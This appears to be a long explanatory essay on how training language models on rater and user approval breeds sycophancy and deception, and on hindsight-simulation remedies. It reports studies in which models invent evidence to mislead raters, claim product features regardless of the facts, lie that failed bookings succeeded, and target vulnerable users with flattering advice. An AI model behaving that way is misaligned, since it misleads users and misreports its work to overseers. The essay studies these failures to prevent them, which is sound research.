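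Such a shift has at least two explanations. People may have learned something. After five minutes with an AI, participants thought it more supportive than they had expected, and a judgement that corrects a mistaken expectation is better than the one it replaces. Or their standards may have changed, in which case the later judgement is not necessarily better. After six months in the canal flat, a renter may have stopped noticing the smell of damp or come to love the water. If they now approve of advice they would have rejected on the day, even with full knowledge of what was coming, it is not obvious which judgement a developer should use.

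Even with hindsight, a rater sees only one of the outcomes. The renter learns what the canal flat was like but never lives in the one on the hill, so they still have to guess whether it would have been better, and by how much. They may blame the assistant for a bad year even if the other flat would have been worse, or thank it for a tolerable year when the other would have been better.

People misled by the advice may never find out. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the renter that landlords may keep the whole deposit if a wall needs repainting. The landlord keeps it, and the renter concludes that the assistant was right. The renter would rate the advice higher after six months than on the day it was given, because events seem to have confirmed it. The record would show the lost deposit, but only someone who knows the law could tell from it that the loss was avoidable.

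## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

A rater who misses a false claim, or a renter who praises advice that will turn out badly, makes one mistake. Training on this feedback exposes users to more false claims and bad advice, because it leads a model to produce more of whatever raters score highly.

Suppose that one in 20 of an assistant's answers misstates tenancy law, in a confident way that raters prefer to any correct answer. A user who gets one answer at random has a 5% chance of getting the error. If the assistant instead writes 16 answers and passes on the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling, the user gets the error whenever at least one of the 16 contains it, which happens 56% of the time. With 64 answers the figure is 96%, although the raters are no more mistaken than before.

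Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If training finds the best possible balance between the reward and InstructGPT's penalty, whose weight is λ, then

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

Suppose the renter thinks the smell in the canal flat is only fresh paint. Before training, the model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the renter in the rest. The table shows how often the model agrees after training if all agreeing answers get the same score and all corrections get a different one.

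| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Agreeing answers after training, λ = 1 | Agreeing answers after training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% |

With a weak penalty, a split of 55 to 45 more than triples the share of agreeing answers, though a developer could easily mistake such a split for noise. Random error, by contrast, moves the split closer to 50 to 50, which weakens whatever lean the raters have without reversing it.

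Unlike the garbled summary about gymnastics, answers that exploit a bias shared by raters will also win over fresh raters.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training increases sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, exactly when exp(score / λ) is higher on average among agreeing answers than among corrections. If the starting model never agrees with a false belief, training does not make it start.

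With a weak penalty, that average depends almost entirely on the highest scores. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score one unit below a correction, but the tenth is unusually warm and scores two units above it. Agreeing answers score lower on average, so training with a strong penalty makes them less common. At λ = 0.1, the high scores of the warm answers outweigh the rest, and training makes agreement more common. A developer who compared only average scores would wrongly expect it to become less common.

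Reward models often favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues tested this with quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of N answers, made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The same reward can therefore make a model less truthful on a large minority of questions even while making it more truthful on most.

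They propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. For the 55–45 split in the table, the penalty is about 0.2 points. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method needs a detector for answers that endorse false beliefs, and a model in training could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

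Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception. They have not tested this. If they are right, a user's thumbs up is more likely to reward sycophancy than an independent rater's comparison is.

### An experiment with real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human feedback makes people worse at spotting its errors. The researchers chose two tasks with known right answers so they could check the raters as well as the models.

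In the first task, a small language model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The raters were 35 people with experience of close reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage. In the second task, another small model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. In each task, raters judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They were paid more for correct verdicts.

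The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for them. They had noticed that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests.

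| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, raters judging the trained model were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the rise. Laziness does not explain it either, since raters used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

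Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the raters' comments suggest that the trained version's quotations and statistics were more convincing and that it no longer argued for one answer and then the other. The comments also suggest that the trained coding model's programs were more tangled, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the official ones.

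As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. The models then gave more correct answers, and the rise in wrong answers accepted as correct was much smaller. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found major bugs in the code:

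- The question-answering model saw only the beginning of each passage, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions had no clear answer in what was left.
- Neither reward model saw the passage at all. Each scored an argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward plausibility but had no means of checking the facts.
- On the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

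A model that can't find the answer can raise its score only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

The researchers then corrected one of the three settings, which used Chatbot Arena comparisons, by giving both the model and the reward model the full passage. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

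To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but cut the passage again. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. They add that the model no longer exploited the reward, because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Requiring accuracy to fall is a strict test of exploitation. The reward still rose with almost no gain in correctness, which resembles the original finding, although no human judged these outputs.

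The original authors reply that the limits were part of the design. They argue that real raters have no time to check long documents, so a reward model without the passage imitates realistic supervision. They also point out that widely used training software shortens long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentioned none of this. The original paper's precedent was an earlier study whose human judges could not read the whole passage either, but had other ways to check an argument.

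The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Raters often lack the evidence behind an answer, but a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text. Still, models sometimes lack information they need. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed the images from questions about charts. OpenAI's o3 model gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, while a later model, which OpenAI had rewarded for saying that a task was impossible, gave them 9% of the time.

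The human results still have some value as evidence. The critics do not dispute that real people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, but they do dispute that ordinary RLHF would produce such models. They did not repeat the human study, the other question-answering setting or the programming task, partly because each corrected run took eight high-end chips about three days. They would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result.

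They also accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They think the claim is clearly true in theory and that the problem has already occurred in deployed products, though with feedback from users rather than hired raters.

### Claims that stop depending on the facts

A model can mislead people about something it represents correctly. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In a simulated shop, the researchers examined a shopping assistant before and after RLHF for immediate satisfaction. Customers could see prices, but only the assistant could see the products' features. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the feature a customer wanted, and an AI judge recorded what it claimed.

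| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures show how much less informative the assistant's claims became. If a customer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a product has the feature, a positive claim from the assistant before training should raise that estimate to 88%. After training, the same claim should raise the estimate only to 59%, because the assistant makes the claim almost regardless of the facts.

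When Liang and colleagues questioned the model separately about the same features, its answers suggested that it was not much more confused about them than before, but its claims had become less closely tied to its own estimates. Meanwhile, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%.

Some of the misleading answers contained no false statements. Misleading someone this way is called paltering. For example, an assistant may praise a fund's past returns and leave out its high risk. A rater who checks each sentence for accuracy would not catch this. The researchers estimated how much each misleading technique reduced the value of customers' choices. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 units after training, a larger increase than for any other technique they studied.

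The effect was much weaker on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, where the same training increased the use of misleading techniques by 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with 27 to 58 in the shop. The shop set-up is unusually favourable to deception because customers rate the assistant before they can find out what they bought.

### Training on users' thumbs

Developers get users' ratings for free, and the ratings come with a conversation that may reveal a lot about the rater. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model could learn from these ratings and conversations. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the experiment with real raters.) Language models played the users and scored the replies. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated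 sixteenth as thumbs down, trained a small safety-trained model on them, and repeated the process several times.

The model developed harmful behaviour in all four of the situations they tested:

- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed out of the user's sight, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about a risky act, it left out the drawbacks and made them more likely to go ahead.
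- When users raised political topics, it agreed with even extreme views.

The failed booking resembles Lang and colleagues' hidden-errors example, except that here the model lies. The researchers admit that the third situation is less realistic, because they had simulated users enjoy the harmful act and then rate the conversation more highly.

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. The researchers therefore ran the first situation again with a mixed population, in which only some users would reward it. Even when those users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their habits, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The profiles described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that description. A developer who looked at average behaviour would see almost nothing wrong, and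 standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Neither of two remedies reliably prevented the harmful behaviour. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce it but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and more often steered users away from booking, which the judge was worse at recognising as harmful.

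When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning might therefore reassure a developer who read it for signs of bad intent.

Williams and colleagues think hired raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. It can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A user who describes their habits, fears and opinions reveals much more that the model can exploit. However, the experiment involved no real users, so it shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how many people would give that feedback.

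### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several months later, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

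OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It believes the thumbs ratings probably contributed because users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

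The tests before launch had the same weakness as the training, because both relied partly on people's approval. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and other signals suggested that they liked it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

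In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction but did not explain in either post how it would measure this. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early trials with real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. If OpenAI scored responses the same way in training and in these tests, some of the improvement may be specific to that scoring method. Like the penalty that Shapira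 and colleagues later analysed, this training counteracts a known bias in the feedback without removing it.

### Real raters, simulated raters and a deployed product

The evidence differs in who supplied the reward and in who judged the results:

| Evidence | Source of the reward | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Reward models trained on real people's judgements | 35 real raters, checked against known answers |
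| Wen and colleagues, programs | Two easy tests that imitate raters | 10 real raters, checked against official tests |
| Chandna and colleagues, corrected run | Reward model with the full passage | Known answers, no raters |
| Shapira and colleagues | Public reward models | Known answers, no raters |
| Liang and colleagues | Satisfaction in a simulated shop | AI judge, checked against known product features |
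| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Mostly an AI judge |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Several rewards, including real users' thumbs | Real users and OpenAI's staff |

Only Wen and colleagues measured how training a model affects real people's ability to spot its errors, and their training set-up was faulty. The GPT-4o episode involved real users of a real product, but no controlled comparison isolates the effect of their ratings. The simulations isolate causes well, but their results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. None of this work checks real raters' verdicts against the truth when the model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

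## Showing raters simulated outcomes before they judge

Raters could judge advice better after seeing its results. But the results of advice about renting a home can take months to appear, and testing bad advice on real renters would harm them. Simulation avoids the delay and the harm. A model predicts what would happen if someone acted on the advice, and the rater sees the prediction before judging.

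The idea of asking people about events that never happened is older than chatbots. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), researchers trained a model of how a simulated environment behaves and used it to generate unusual courses of action for a person to judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, brought simulated events to AI advice. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has five steps:

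1. The assistant advises a simulated user, such as a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution.
2. The simulated user makes a decision, such as which set to buy.
3. A world model produces the outcome, such as whether that set has 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator, who may be a person or an AI judge, sees the conversation and the outcome and then judges the advice.
5. Developers train the assistant on these judgements, either through a reward model or with Direct Preference Optimization.

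The simulated outcomes affect training only through the raters' judgements. In the paper's equations, the reward model scores only a prompt and an answer, so it has to predict what an evaluator would say in hindsight. An assistant can still exploit errors in that prediction, as it can in ordinary RLHF.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues explain the benefit by defining two values. Each is an average of the user's expected utility, EU(s), over the possible states of the world, s. They use different probabilities:

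foresight value = Σ b(s) · EU(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · EU(s)

Here b(s) is the probability that a person assigns to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the world model's probability. The assistant's words can change b(s), but they cannot change P(s) if developers leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

Suppose the canal flat is worth 5 units to the renter if it is dry and −4 if it is damp, while the hill flat is worth 1. The world model gives the canal flat a 20% chance of being dry, so its average value is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 4, or −2.2. After hearing the advice, the renter chooses whichever flat seems better.

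| What the assistant says about the canal flat | Renter's estimate that it is dry | Flat rented | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is probably damp | 20% | Hill | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| It is dry | 90% | Canal | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| It is dry, in warmer words | 95% | Canal | 4.6 | −2.2 |

The false claim raises the foresight value because it makes the renter more optimistic, but it lowers the hindsight value because it leads the renter to the worse flat. The warmer wording raises the foresight value further without changing the hindsight value. Training therefore favours the warm false claim if it uses foresight values and the warning if it uses hindsight values.

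A model rewarded for changing beliefs can quickly learn to make up claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models for shifting a simulated listener's beliefs. After 100 training steps against a stubborn listener, invented claims on one test set rose from about one per game to more than six.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the world model makes mistakes, because the assistant cannot cause those mistakes by what it says. This removes the reward for persuasion, but an assistant can still be rewarded because of a mistake it did not cause. If the world model wrongly gave the canal flat a 90% chance of being dry, the flat's hindsight value would be 4.1, and training would favour any advice that got the renter to take it.

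### How far ahead the simulation must run

A simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about what this costs, under these assumptions:

- The evaluator sees N steps of what follows and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with reliability b.
- The reward at each step lies between a fixed minimum and maximum.
- Each step counts γ times as much as the step before it, where γ is less than 1.

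If D is the true difference in total reward between two courses of events, the probability that the evaluator prefers the first lies between the two values of

1 / (1 + exp(−b(D ± E))), where E = γ^(N+1) · (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

The error term E shrinks as the simulation length N grows, so a long enough simulation brings the evaluator's choices as close as desired to those of someone who sees everything. Ordinary RLHF uses no simulation, so it corresponds to N = 0.

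"Long enough" can be very long. Suppose that each step is a month, rewards run from −1 to 1, and γ is 0.9. E is then 18 at N = 0, about 5.1 after 12 months and about 0.4 after three years. If one piece of advice is better by one unit and b = 1, an evaluator who saw everything would prefer it 73% of the time. With three years of hindsight, the theorem implies a figure between 64% and 80%. With one year, the evaluator could still almost always prefer the worse advice in the worst case, where everything after the cut-off favours the better advice.

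The theorem covers only the events the cut-off hides. It assumes that what the evaluator sees is accurate, but a simulation tends to become less reliable the further it runs. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related method that rewards a reply for its predicted effect on a simulated user's later states. The method worked best when the simulation ran two turns ahead. Longer simulations added noise from later replies, which made it harder to tell what the original reply had contributed.

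### Training on simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues tested their method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. In each case the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the full listing, which sometimes left a feature unspecified, but the user had to ask. (Liang and colleagues later used assistants from this experiment to measure misleading claims in *Machine Bullshit*.)

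The assistants were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the user, produced the outcomes and judged the advice. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and they tested the results on 1,200 further cases.

They defined true utility by the user's purchase:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
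- Buying an option that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Buying an option that has the feature scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If a shop sells 8K televisions at $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who needs 8K gets a utility of 1 from buying the first and 0.77 from buying the second. Buying a $1,010 set without 8K gives the customer a utility of −1.

After training on immediate feedback with a reward model, Llama-2-7B had an average utility of −0.71 in the shop. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the required feature. Customers' ratings still averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Direct Preference Optimization was less harmful, with an average utility of −0.51.

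With hindsight feedback, average utility was 0.18 under both training methods. This is a large improvement, but only slightly better than the 0 that customers would have scored by always leaving without buying. Utility was still 0.12 when the researchers replaced the larger world model with the small assistant's own model. In the restaurant and course settings, too, immediate feedback raised satisfaction but reduced utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

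These results come from partial hindsight, in which the evaluator learns about the chosen option but not the others. The researchers also tried full hindsight, which reveals everything, and found that ratings and utility then rose together. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, but an assistant can exploit what the evaluator doesn't see. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain about the outcome. An evaluator would have needed to see the cheaper model to notice the problem.

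### The study with 200 people

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with real people, one trained on immediate feedback and one trained with partial hindsight. Each of 200 participants received a shopping task with a required feature, asked the assistant about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their item had the feature, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

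| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have no reason to prefer either assistant. But the later ratings differ by more than a point, and nearly two thirds of the first assistant's buyers wanted their money back. The hindsight-trained assistant's immediate ratings also correlated with the utility its users got. The other assistant's did not, as one would expect if it claimed that products had features almost regardless of whether they did.

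The study supports the claim that people change their minds about advice when they learn that it was false. It is weaker evidence about advice in general. Participants were role-playing and lost no money on a bad purchase. The 100 people per assistant judged a small set of replies, which the researchers had generated beforehand for only ten shopping scenarios. The outcome was also a single fact that the researchers knew for certain and revealed within minutes, whereas a renter would have to wait for the damp to appear.

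### Performance on other tasks

Liang and colleagues also gave the Llama-3-8B assistants standard tests of truthfulness and privacy, although they had trained them only on shopping.

| Test | Original model | After immediate feedback | After hindsight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding invented claims, average of four tasks (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Recognising invented claims in answers to questions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
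| Changing answers to suit a user's preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to reveal private email addresses (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The hindsight-trained assistant did better than the one trained on immediate feedback on every test in the table, but some of the differences arose because immediate feedback made the model worse. One test was a yes-or-no task of recognising invented claims, where guessing would be right about half the time. On this test, hindsight training raised the original model's accuracy by only one percentage point, while immediate feedback lowered it by seven.

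Its gains over the original model were larger for avoiding invented claims and for refusing to reveal addresses. The shop rewards admitting that information is missing instead of supplying something plausible, and that habit may explain both gains. The paper gives no margins of error for these tests, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

### What an AI judge can miss

All the training feedback came from an AI judge, although real people evaluated the finished assistants. Liang and colleagues checked this judge in ten shopping scenarios, each with 30 participants who said which of two shops they preferred. The judge agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases and other actions matched those of participants 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small test, since a judge that agreed with the majority in only three quarters of all scenarios would still match it in all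 ten about one time in 18. Comparing the judge with the majority also leaves out how much the participants disagreed with one another.

The judge sees the outcome but also reads the conversation, and answers a question about how satisfactory the service was. Charming advice could therefore win a comparison when two outcomes are similar, and a good excuse might make the judge more lenient about a bad outcome. Leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt does not reduce this risk.

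The simulated outcomes also involved very little forecasting. The listing shows whether a television has 8K resolution, and utility depended only on one required feature and the price. The outcome of advice about the canal flat depends on the weather, the landlord, and the renter's health and tolerance for the smell. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a world model may not capture a process with many stages. They also note that people with different preferences would value the same outcome differently, and suggest tailoring simulations to individual users.

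Simulations can be good enough to train on when the rules are clear. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a small model practised office tasks in a simulated environment and scored 64.7 on tasks involving two applications and 34.5 on tasks involving three. Practice in the real environment led to scores of 60.8 and 28.6. The researchers think the simulation helped by giving fuller error messages, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. However, calendar software follows fixed rules, and its errors appear at once.

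### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Hindsight simulation also needs a simulated user who reacts to advice as a real person would. If the simulated renter believes everything, the assistant gets no credit for being convincing when it is right. Bad advice looks harmless if the renter questions everything and so never follows it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people carrying out 165 customer-service tasks with 31 simulated users. On an index of similarity to human users, groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 against one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave all their information at the start. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. They also rated the assistant too generously. GPT-5.1, for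 example, overrated its overall performance by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

Such errors can teach an assistant the wrong tactics. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) argues that if a sales simulator leaves out customers' resistance to pressure, it rewards pressure that real customers would ignore or punish. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models playing students responded in much the same way whether feedback addressed their misconception or a different one. The weaker models responded to the mere presence of detail. An assistant that practised on these students could learn to give detailed explanations without finding out what the student had misunderstood.

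The clearest evidence that the choice of simulator affects real users comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, which is the usual approach. Another was the same model trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants.

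The assistant that had practised on the role-playing model beat the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, even though its reward had risen during training. The assistant that had practised on the simulator fitted to real messages beat the original 58% of the time. In automated tests, a larger fitted simulator produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing model didn't. The fitted simulator's advantage was greatest on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and there was no significant difference on mathematics or coding.

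Liang and colleagues used a role-playing model for their customers, so fitting it to real customers' messages might improve their method. But those messages show how people talk to an assistant, not how their purchases turned out. Simulating a longer conversation has the same limit. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating the turns that would follow it, which can reveal that a vague answer leads to confusion, but not what happens outside the conversation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model talked to a simulated user for several turns and was rewarded with the average of a reward model's scores for its replies. It exploited the reward model with some of the same tricks as in single replies, such as asking several questions at once.

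### A panel of simulated users

A single simulation may involve an unusual user or a lucky outcome. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) tests one way to deal with lucky outcomes, by sampling 30 possible continuations of a social situation for each action and averaging their results. Gupta (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback*, proposes a way to deal with both problems. The proposal consists of definitions and proofs, without experiments.

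For each answer, developers draw a panel of simulated users from the kinds of people who would ask the question. Each user acts on the answer, a world model produces the outcome, and a grader scores it from 0 to 1. The reward is the average score. Gupta's bound on sampling error implies that about 740 users are enough for the panel's average to fall within 0.05 of the true average 95% of the time. Simulating that many users for every answer in a training run would be expensive.

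Some users may give high grades to an answer that does not help them, for example because it flatters them. Suppose that a share ε of the panel can be manipulated in this way. Let W* be the average welfare from the best honest answer, W† the welfare that the manipulative answer gives everyone else, and G the grade it gets from the users it manipulates. Its average grade is

(1 − ε) · W† + ε · G

The honest answer gets W*, so manipulation earns the higher reward when

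ε > (W* − W†) / (G − W†)

If W* is 0.60, W† is 0.55 and G is 1, the threshold is 0.05/0.45, or about 11%. It falls to 0.01/0.41, or about 2.4%, if W† is 0.59, and rises to 0.40/0.80, or 50%, if W† is 0.20. A manipulative answer that is almost as good as the honest one for most people can therefore win with very few manipulable users on the panel.

Gupta uses this formula to explain why 2% of users were enough to cause manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment. But the formula applies to an answer that everyone receives, and the model in that experiment targeted the 2%. A second argument in Gupta's note fits the experiment better. If developers collect grades only from the people who received an answer, a model can send its manipulative answers to people who will praise them. Every grade for those answers is then G, and the threshold falls to zero.

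Gupta's remedy is to grade every answer on a fresh panel that represents everyone who might ask the question, regardless of who received the answer. Targeting manipulable users then doesn't raise the model's score, because they make up the same share of every panel. But the remedy depends on which parts of a request count as the question. If a renter writes "I always do what you tell me", the request itself reveals vulnerability, and a panel of people who would write the same thing may consist mostly of manipulable users. Developers could leave that sentence out when they draw the panel, but if they also leave out the renter's asthma, the panel will misjudge advice that depends on it.

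### Discarding the extreme grades

Representative panels still include some users who can be manipulated, so Gupta replaces the ordinary average with a trimmed mean. The trimmed mean discards the highest share α of grades and the lowest share α, then averages the rest.

In the case with a threshold of 11%, if 15% of users can be manipulated, the manipulative answer gets an average grade of 0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.62, which beats the honest answer's 0.60. With α at 20%, trimming removes all the manipulated grades along with some honest ones, so the average falls to 0.55 and the honest answer wins. If more than 20% of users can be manipulated, some of their grades remain after trimming, and a larger panel does not help.

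Trimming may discard extreme grades that are accurate. Suppose that advice to take a cheap flat gives 90% of renters a welfare of 0.65 and the other 10%, who have asthma, a welfare of 0. The average is 0.585, so advice that gives everyone 0.60 is better. A 20% trim discards every grade from the renters with asthma, which raises the score of the cheap-flat advice to 0.65, so training selects that advice instead. Trimming would also discard grades that reflect real benefits to only a few people. Gupta acknowledges that the trimmed mean does not measure average welfare, and proves only that it ranks answers correctly when the difference between them is large enough.

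The required difference is

W* − W† > 4α + 2ε / (1 − 2α) + an allowance for sampling error

With 11% of users open to manipulation and a 12% trim, the first two terms add up to about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the answers in the example differ by 0.05. Trimming may still rank them correctly, as it did above, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Gupta says the constants are worst-case and that trimming does less harm when users' grades are close together.

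All of this also assumes that ordinary simulated users' grades match their true welfare, which Gupta calls calibration. The note shows that small errors can reverse the ranking. If two answers differ by 0.05, and the simulation underrates the better one and overrates the worse one by slightly more than 0.025 each, the worse one wins even with an unlimited panel and no users open to manipulation. The simulated users are likely to share such errors, because one language model would probably play all 740 of them. For example, a world model trained on nothing about damp in canal flats will leave it out of every simulated tenancy.

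Gupta says that trimming cannot correct a simulator that misjudges typical users, and that developers must show that theirs does not. For some open-ended tasks, such as writing a code change, they can avoid the problem by running the project's tests instead of simulating a user's response. But to check whether a simulated tenancy is realistic, they would have to compare it with what happened to real renters.

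## Learning from what users say and do next

Real users react to advice without anyone having to simulate them. A renter who asks about the two flats might correct the advice ("You left out the bus fare") or report an error ("That link is dead"). They might also ask a follow-up question ("Good point, what should I ask at the viewing?"), which suggests that the advice was good enough to build on. Some replies are hindsight feedback, such as when a programmer runs the assistant's code, sees it fail and pastes in the error message.

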